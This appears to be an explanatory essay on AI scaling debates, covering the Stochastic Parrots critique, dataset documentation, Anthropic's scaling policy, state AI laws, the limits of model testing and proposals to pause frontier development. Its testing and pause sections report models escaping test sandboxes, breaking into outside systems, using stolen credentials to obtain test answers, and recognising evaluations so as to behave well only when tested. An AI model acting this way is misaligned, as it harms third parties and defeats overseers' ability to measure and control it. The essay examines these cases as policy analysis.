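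The story claims that the octopus doesn't know what the messages mean, and that it will therefore fail at something new. The second claim, about ability, has fared badly as a forecast for language models, which now routinely give sensible answers to questions like the one about the bear. A defender could reply that the models have read a great deal about bears, while the octopus had only small talk to learn from. But no training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until Alpöge and Claude found one in November 2026.

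Bender and colleagues wrote that models succeed only in "tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". If this sets a limit on what models can do, the limit allows much more than readers in 2021 would have thought. The claim could also mean that any task a model can do counts as one that can be approached this way, in which case it doesn't predict what models will be able to do.

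The claim about understanding is harder to test, partly because it contains several claims. Bender and colleagues say that a language model's text isn't grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. Experiments on what happens inside networks count against the claim about a model of the world. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, which shows that it had learned something about the game behind the text and was using it.

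Othello is a small, closed world, and a list of moves determines the position completely. Ordinary text is a much less complete record of the world. The experiment therefore shows that a system can learn a model of what text is about from form alone, but not how good such a model would be for bears or illness. There is also some evidence from larger systems. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that one of the company's Claude models, when writing a rhyming poem, represented a possible rhyme internally before it began the line, and that changing this representation changed the line. This is hard to reconcile with the critics' claim that language models put text together "haphazardly".

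None of these experiments shows that a model intends to communicate. Someone who defines understanding by intention, as Bender and Koller do, can accept all the results and still deny that models understand, but someone who defines it by what a system can work out and use will probably disagree. Bender and Koller's argument was about systems trained only on form, and many current models also learn from images, or from reinforcement learning in which a program checks their answers. Bender has continued to make the case, including in the 2023 talk *ChatGP-why*.

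In practice, their point about responsibility matters more than the definition. There may be nobody responsible for a machine's words, yet readers treat them as if there were. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so it gave no sign of the mistake. More capable models make such errors less often, but this also gives readers less reason to check. Responsibility matters less for a mathematical proof, which a computer can verify whatever its author meant, than for a medical record or a witness statement, which is useful only if somebody can take responsibility for it.

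### Were researchers measuring the wrong thing?

Bender and colleagues also accused the field of mistaking high test scores for progress in understanding language. In 2018, Google's model BERT set records on tests meant to measure language understanding and common sense. Much of the field then turned to BERT and similar models, and about 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences cited BERT. They thought this focus took time away from methods that try to capture meaning, and from smaller, carefully chosen datasets that could serve more languages.

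The critics had good evidence that test scores could mislead. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test in which a model must choose the assumption that makes an argument work. BERT scored 77%, only three points below the average for untrained people. But certain words, such as "not", appeared more often in the right answers. When Niven and Kao balanced the test so that these clues no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance.

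This warning about tests has held up, since the models that fell short on Epoch AI's own research in 2026 had excellent benchmark scores. The charge of misdirected effort is less convincing if the goal was useful language technology, since the research that began with BERT and GPT led to systems that translate, answer questions and write programs. If the goal was to learn how understanding works, better scores alone contributed little. Much of what researchers have learned about understanding comes from looking inside the networks, and the critics had recommended more work on how machines achieve their results.

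### Are the harms really about size?

In January 2021 the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg published *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, a short reply to the final version of the paper. Goldberg (2021) agrees with most of the paper and urges people to read it, but thinks it wrongly blames model size. In his view, "not a single criticism or concern in the paper is actually about model size", because a small model can also be wasteful, learn from bad text and produce racist output, and some of the largest models are unusually efficient. The paper's focus on size might therefore lead people to conclude that small models are safe.

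This is right about several of the harms. GShard has over three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but took about a fiftieth of the electricity to train. Shrinking a model doesn't remove the stereotypes it learned.

But Goldberg overstates the case. Bender and colleagues cite a study in which attackers got models to output personal information from their training text, and larger models were more vulnerable. They also explain that once a dataset is too large to document, nobody can find out what caused a harm or hold anyone responsible for it. When Gebru pointed out that they had meant the amount of data as well as the size of the model, Goldberg answered that what mattered was quality. But quality gets harder to check as the amount of data grows. A reader commented that larger models are also harder to study because they take more hardware to run.

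Goldberg also criticises the paper for being politically one-sided. He thinks it assumes that a model should reflect the world as its authors would like it to be, without considering that it could instead reflect language as people use it. For example, novelists need characters who swear, and a model that had never seen a slur couldn't recognise abuse.

The paper doesn't propose such a model. Bender and colleagues criticise word filters partly because they remove text in which people reclaim slurs, and they want more writing by the people those slurs target. They also say that any definition of inappropriate language is political. Goldberg acknowledged a day later that one could read the section on harms as a list of things to consider instead of a set of rules, and said he would have few objections to that reading.

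But he was right that the paper says little about people who disagree with its values. It recommends choosing training text thoughtfully but doesn't say who should choose or how they should settle disputes. Developers have since adopted something close to his alternative. They first train a model on language as people use it, then limit its output in post-training. That leaves the political decision about those limits mostly to the companies.

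## What would it mean to document and test models before scaling further?

Two groups have proposed conditions that developers should meet before building a larger model. The 2021 critics wanted researchers to plan and document their work before starting. Since 2023, AI companies have instead tested models for dangerous abilities as they scaled, and Anthropic at first promised to stop scaling if its safeguards fell behind. Both ideas have since influenced legislation, mostly through duties to publish information.

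### Planning before building

Bender and colleagues recommend that researchers estimate a model's financial cost and environmental impact before deciding to build it. They also want researchers to choose training text for the task at hand instead of taking whatever is easy to download. Otherwise, a team can incur "documentation debt", meaning it has an undocumented dataset that is now too large to document. Recording where a source came from takes a few minutes when it is added, but nobody can go back and do that for each of billions of pages. Bender and colleagues therefore propose budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover.

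The paper also recommends "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. A team planning a medical chatbot might imagine that a patient took a dangerous dose, and realise that the chatbot's training text includes decades-old dosage advice. Pre-mortems draw attention to the worst case, which an average test score hides. In a related method, value sensitive design, designers start by listing the people a system will affect, including those who never use it, and ask them what they care about. For Facebook's translation software, that list would have included people whose posts the police might read.

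Bender and colleagues want all this to happen early, because researchers who are already committed to an idea are less likely to change course when they see evidence of harm. They admit nobody can explore every use of a general-purpose model, but think exploring the likely ones still helps. Most of this advice is compatible with building very large models, but the rule about collecting only what one can document could limit the size of the training set and therefore of the model.

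### What the documents record

By 2021 there were three well-known kinds of document for this purpose, and people who worked on the Stochastic Parrots paper had helped create all of them.

- Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. A datasheet answers several dozen questions about why people made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it.
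- Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in the same year, specifically for language. A data statement describes who produced the text, in what variety of which language and in what situation, and who labelled it.
- Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses, the uses to avoid, and its test results for different groups of people.

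OpenAI didn't write a data statement for GPT-2's training text, but its published description of the text is enough to fill in most of one:

| Heading | Entry for GPT-2's training text |
|---|---|
| Reason for choosing the text | Reddit users had linked to the page in a post with at least three points, which OpenAI took as a sign of quality |
| Language variety | Almost all English; dialects unknown |
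| Writers | Unknown |
| Labellers | None, though Reddit users did the selecting |
| Situation | Written for the web; linked to before the end of 2017 |
| Kind of text | About 8 million documents (40 gigabytes) on many subjects, without Wikipedia |

The entry for the writers matters most for the critics' concerns about whose words a model learns from. It reads "unknown", and finding out who wrote 8 million web pages would now be practically impossible. The statement is still useful, because a hospital that wanted to use GPT-2 with elderly patients would learn that nobody had checked whether the text included writing by people like them.

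### Can a large model have documented data?

BLOOM, released in July 2022, is a good test because its developers set out to document their data and still built a model with 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. Several hundred volunteers took part in the year-long project, which the company Hugging Face coordinated with funding from the French government. They gathered 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. They chose and documented the sources for about 62% of the text by hand and took the other 38% from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages.

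French research agencies provided computing time worth an estimated €3 million to train BLOOM, which doesn't include the volunteers' work. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues calculated that training took 433 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is a third of the electricity used to train GPT-3 and less than a twentieth of the emissions. Emissions were so much lower mainly because France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. On a broad set of English tests, BLOOM did about as well as the original GPT-3, although only 30% of its training text was English. It was well behind the best models of 2022.

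Documentation probably wasn't the main reason BLOOM was behind. It had about two training tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's paper recommending 20 came out a few weeks after training began. But following that advice would have taken 3.5 trillion tokens, and the volunteers had documented the sources of only about 230 billion (assuming those sources' share of the tokens matches their share of the bytes). BLOOM therefore shows that a team can document much of the data for a model like GPT-3, but not that volunteers could do this for the much larger training sets developers use today.

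A company could pay people to document its models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. Of that, IBM spent $4 million on processing data and $2 million on the final pretraining run. Data processing covers much more than documentation, and the model has only 8 billion parameters. Still, a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one run could afford far more documentation than BLOOM's volunteers could provide.

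### How much developers disclose

The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they disclose the size of their training data. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. That year, IBM got 95, the highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

The method explains part of the fall. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same from 2024 to 2025, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. Seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, so the researchers had to search for information about the rest. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

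Companies disclose least about the 2021 critics' concerns. Eight of the 13 companies got no points for describing the properties of their training data. Twelve published tests of their models' abilities, but none disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training text, which readers need to know to interpret the scores. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Developers disclosed least about compute for the models that probably used the most.

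Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The companies also regard their compute as a competitive advantage. IBM got full marks for disclosing how it built its model, so these pressures don't fully explain the secrecy. But IBM mostly sells to other businesses and doesn't compete to build the most capable model.

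The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. They fill in an official template, naming large public datasets, saying whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data, and listing the top 10% of the websites they collected from, by amount of content. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The summary is much less detailed than a datasheet. To report the amount of text, a developer can tick a box marked "1 billion to 10 trillion tokens", a range that would include both GPT-3's training set and one thirty times larger. The summary should help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their website, but it won't show who wrote the text or whose writing the filters removed.

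### Letting tests decide

Safety frameworks, which AI companies began to publish in 2023, are mainly about catastrophes that a more capable model could cause. They have three parts: a level of dangerous ability, the safeguards that a model at that level requires, and what the company will do if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic published the first one, and 11 other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's name for its framework.)

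The first version, from Anthropic (2023), sets out AI Safety Levels modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk that misuse would cause a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would have to protect it well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it. Before releasing it, the company would need strong measures against misuse.

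Anthropic wrote that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't keep up with these requirements. It also wrote that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make the same danger acceptable in its own. The promise became weaker over time:

| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards weren't ready |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause or delay, except in an extreme emergency |
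| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause or delay, but perhaps lower the requirements if a competitor reached the same level without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay a highly capable model only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk |

The exception added in 2024 was in a footnote. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

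Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its level 3 safeguards and publish a list of safety goals, along with a Risk Report every three to six months. For more advanced models, the policy used to require protection against theft by the best-resourced governments, but it now recommends this to the industry instead.

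The company's main reason is that one developer can't control the total risk. If Anthropic paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) adds that the thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the strongest security measures would need their help.

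The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to pause. Williams and Freund accept this argument and think an honest statement of what Anthropic will do is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They were less upset than others about losing the promise because they had never expected the company to pause. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that an admission of high risk in a report won't get the same attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

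thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers consider the change a broken commitment, and some conclude that safety promises from AI companies are worthless. They have a point about when the new promise applies. Suppose that Anthropic and a careless competitor are about equally advanced. Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead, and not all its competitors are careful, so neither condition for a delay is met. Safeguards are most likely to give way to competition in this situation, and Anthropic's own explanation for the change assumes that it could well arise. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

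The framework did lead to safeguards. Anthropic developed programs that block requests for help with biological weapons and began using them in May 2025. But they didn't run on conversations with the company's contractors until April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August Risk Report, which is some evidence that the reports are useful. The gap also shows that after a company adopts a safeguard, someone still has to check that it is running everywhere.

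### What the state laws require

Three American states have turned parts of these frameworks into law. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

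Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Until then, outsiders will largely have to rely on what the companies choose to show them.

These laws make it riskier for a company to ignore its own framework, but they let the company decide much of what the framework contains. In California, a developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would allow Anthropic's February 2026 change. The European Commission has stronger powers, since it can evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported in August 2026.

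California also defines frontier models by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that. The law covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model may not apply to most of its releases. A law that uses compute to identify dangerous models will miss more of them as training becomes more efficient.

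### The limits of testing

A test can show that a model is able to do something, but failing the test is much weaker evidence that the model can't. The model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or because it is hiding the ability. Tests can also be too easy. When METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, the model did too well for METR to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

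A different problem with tests of behaviour is that models may recognise them. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in 2025 by showing models transcripts of tests and of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 100 real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would then see, on average, one dangerous act in 1,000 tests and underestimate the risk tenfold.

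Rare failures are hard to rule out, even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could be 3 in 10,000. For a model used a billion times a day, that would allow 300,000 failures a day. Passing more tests lowers this limit, but only if the tests resemble real use.

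Testing can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems while being tested for hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, the models were running without their normal safeguards. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. It then searched 481 million and found no others as serious. A rule requiring developers to test dangerous abilities before scaling further should therefore also require them to contain the tests.

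Because no single test is decisive, companies now combine many kinds of evidence into an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, for example at sabotaging work without anyone noticing. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, up from very low in February.

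METR's reviews show how much of this rests on judgement. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

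The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker each time a developer trains a more capable one. Anthropic expects this, and writes in its 2026 policy that developers will later also need evidence from monitoring and from the models' behaviour. The argument may already be close to its limits in at least one area. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

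## Should scaling be paused or slowed?

If developers can't test and safeguard new models as fast as they build them, they could build them more slowly. People who want this have two quite different reasons. One is that scaling brings too little benefit to justify the money, energy and harm it involves. The other is that scaling gives models new abilities faster than anyone can understand or control them.

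### Two arguments that need different evidence

The argument from harm comes mostly from the 2021 critics, and it depends on who is harmed by scaling and who benefits. It would be weaker if larger models did valuable things for many people, or if most of the harm would continue even with models kept at their current size. The mathematical proofs of 2026 and the popularity of free chatbots have weakened the claim that scaling brings few benefits. But neither helps people in Memphis who live near a data centre's gas turbines, so the objection that scaling harms people unfairly could still hold however capable models become.

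The oversight argument depends on abilities continuing to grow quickly while methods of control fall behind. It would be weaker if abilities plateaued for a long time, or if a test could reliably detect when models hide what they can do. The evidence currently mostly supports the argument. The time horizons METR measures are still growing quickly, and METR isn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from misaligned models.

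Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakened the argument that scaling brings nothing new, but it also gave people more reason to worry about what the next model will be able to do. A stall in progress would have the opposite effect.

A person can still accept both arguments. They might think that language models are becoming very good at breaking into computers, and that the public gets too little in return for the cost and the danger. Or they might not know whether scaling will keep working, but expect it to waste a fortune if it fails and get out of control if it succeeds. This second view leaves out the possibility that scaling and the safeguards both work, so anyone who holds it still has to say how likely that is. Believing that models can only repeat patterns in their training text is inconsistent with believing that they will soon outwit their developers.

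The two arguments also call for different remedies. A slowdown meant to let oversight catch up can end once it has, and people can keep using existing models in the meantime. Someone worried about biased output or exploited workers wants changes to the existing models and has no reason to stop asking for them after six months.

### The 2023 letter and the critics it cited

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They thought the labs were in an out-of-control race and weren't planning for the consequences, which might include a flood of propaganda, job losses and even the loss of control over civilisation. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the Apple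 co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to DP Tribune's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the proposed six-month pause would let other AI research continue and companies keep selling existing systems. The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They hoped the labs would use the six months to agree on how to proceed more safely. Their precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

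The letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper as evidence of AI's risks. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who co-wrote that paper, replied within days that the letter focused on the wrong risks. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as labelling machine-made media. But they argued, in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that the harms of AI already exist and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing the exploitation of workers.

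They saw the letter as harmful, not just incomplete. In a longer extract in Axbom's *I also urge* (2023), they called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They said such language exaggerates what the systems can do and deceives people about what the systems are. This follows from the 2021 paper's claim that readers imagine a mind behind fluent text. Bender wrote on Twitter, in a post that *AI open letter* reproduces, that the risks had "never been about 'too powerful AI'". She instead listed concentrated power, oppression, and damage to public information and the natural environment. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people don't have.

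The institute replied that it cared about present harms too, and that training compute could serve as a measure of power. Its reply about harms is fair, but a pause in training would have done almost nothing about the systems people were already using. The critics' complaint about exaggerated abilities has held up less well. In May 2026 Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted Bender still calling the companies' warnings "unsubstantiated claims of power". Two months later OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into another company.

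No leading lab paused in 2023. A pause on larger pretraining runs alone would not have stopped most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, because that progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

### From pausing to pacing

Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is more radical. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The grounds include mass unemployment, lost freedoms, threats to national security and human extinction. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute argued that AI tools could still help solve pressing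 problems without superintelligence.

When the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the statement, over 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians and commentators from left and right. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. A short statement can attract so many signers partly because it leaves the hard questions open, such as who would decide that scientists agree and which model would be the first to break the ban.

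Employees of several AI developers published the next letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control, and that no company or country wanted to be the only one to hold back.

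akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, recorded 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces an early count by company, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. That is a small minority of staff, but it includes many of the people who know most about the unreleased models.

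A security breach had made the risk more concrete. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained the answers to the hacking test they were taking. OpenAI paused some of its training in response, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

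Some people thought the letter was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. TheZvi replied that the letter was deliberately vague so that people could sign it even if they disagreed about how large the risks were or whether it was time to act.

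On 4 September the lawmakers behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois urged the labs to slow down together. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face breach could do enormous damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

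Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, then reaching agreements with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported the general direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the four biggest labs as putting safety ahead of growth. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

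The leaders repeated their calls on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would let the government block risky training. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Hassabis backed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, and that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models altogether.

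Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits are so large.

### Would rivals carry on?

A company that slows down alone may lose its customers and researchers to a less careful one. The July signers accepted this, so they asked for tools that would let everyone slow down at once and check that the others were doing so. The objection is strong against a unilateral pause but much weaker against a coordinated one.

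Other countries are harder to include. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute replied that a six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building something uncontrollable. Amodei now hopes for "even an extra year or two". If American developers lead Chinese ones by less than that, they can't slow down for that long and stay ahead unless China also slows down or can't get enough chips. Amodei wants talks with China and continued limits on chip exports. Nolan reports that some experts suggest a deal like nuclear arms treaties, with each side checking the other's compliance.

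Coordination also carries a legal risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Antitrust law is partly meant to stop companies from agreeing to offer customers something worse, and subscribers could see a delayed model that way.

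Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If a law set the same limits for everyone, companies would have less need to agree on them privately.

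### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

A slowdown can create an overhang, which is a stock of unused chips, methods or finished models that developers can use when the slowdown ends. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains how different limits create different overhangs. If companies are barred from training better models but can still do research, they accumulate unused methods, which a rival might steal. If they move chips from building better models to safety work, they can move them back. If they only delay releases, they still have the stronger models internally.

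Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best models improve by one point a month, and that oversight must be ready before they reach a critical level 24 points above today's. Developers stop training stronger models for 12 months but keep doing some research. When the pause ends, they apply all of that research at once, and progress then continues at one point a month.

| Share of normal progress stored up during the pause | Jump when the pause ends | Month in which models reach the critical level | Time gained |
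|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | None | 24 | None |
| None | None | 36 | 12 months |
| Half | 6 points | 30 | 6 months |
| All | 12 points | 24 | None |

In the last row, the pause gains no time and does some harm, because researchers never get to study models between today's level and 12 points above it. If all the delayed progress arrives at once when the pause ends, and a race then improves models by 1.5 points a month, they reach the critical level in month 20, four months earlier than without the pause.

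How much time the pause gains also depends on how it ends and how far models are from the critical level. If developers have to apply their stored methods gradually, so that models still improve by only one point a month, the pause gains the full 12 months even with the largest overhang. If the critical level were only six points away, models would reach it in month 6 without a pause and no earlier than month 12 with one, so the pause would gain at least six months however much progress was stored up.

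Larsen and colleagues make the same point in general terms. An overhang is a reason against slowing AI only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good, and it may not if the limits last or are lifted gradually. They point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, but they still favour slowing it now.

OpenAI may have accidentally created an overhang. If gw is right that OpenAI's pretraining stalled for two years and then caught up in 2026, unused research and chips produced a sudden improvement once the obstacle was gone. This makes the worry about jumps plausible, though nobody knows where OpenAI's models would be now without the stall.

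### What would the extra time be worth?

Pausing or slowing down helps only if researchers can use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares studying them to make later models safe to studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he expects a year or two of work on them to reduce the risk greatly.

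In the invented example, suppose half of normal progress is stored up, and researchers get only half as much done during the pause because they lack stronger models. They then do six months' worth of research during the 12-month pause, and the 18 months that follow bring the total to 24, the same as without a pause. If today's models are as useful to study as Amodei says, the pause should slow research less than this. Models can also help do the research. One commenter whom TheZvi quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed their mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers.

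Amodei probably underrates what researchers could have done in 2023. The Othello experiment on what networks represent used a small transformer, and some methods for looking inside models don't require the newest one. The argument about stronger models can also be made at any time, since the next model will usually be more realistic to study than the current one. Anyone who relies on it should say which experiments are impossible today.

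The most serious harm from waiting is that people may die who would otherwise have lived. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects that AI will be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 600,000 more deaths.

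People who favor slowing down reply that it may prevent more deaths than it causes. If the catastrophe they fear would kill all eight billion people, a year's delay would break even in expected lives by making it 0.0075 percentage points less likely. Both the one in a hundred and the size of the catastrophe are assumptions, and nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so the calculation doesn't settle the matter. But it does show that the disagreement is about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, and people who think it wouldn't reduce the risk at all have good reason to oppose any delay.

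Slowing frontier development also leaves existing models in use, and many of their benefits have barely reached people. Hospitals, for example, could use the time to learn to use the tools they already have.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argues that assessments and audits have a fixed cost, which a large lab can absorb, especially if it sells one family of models. That cost would be unaffordable, he says, for the many small, customised models that businesses are beginning to use.

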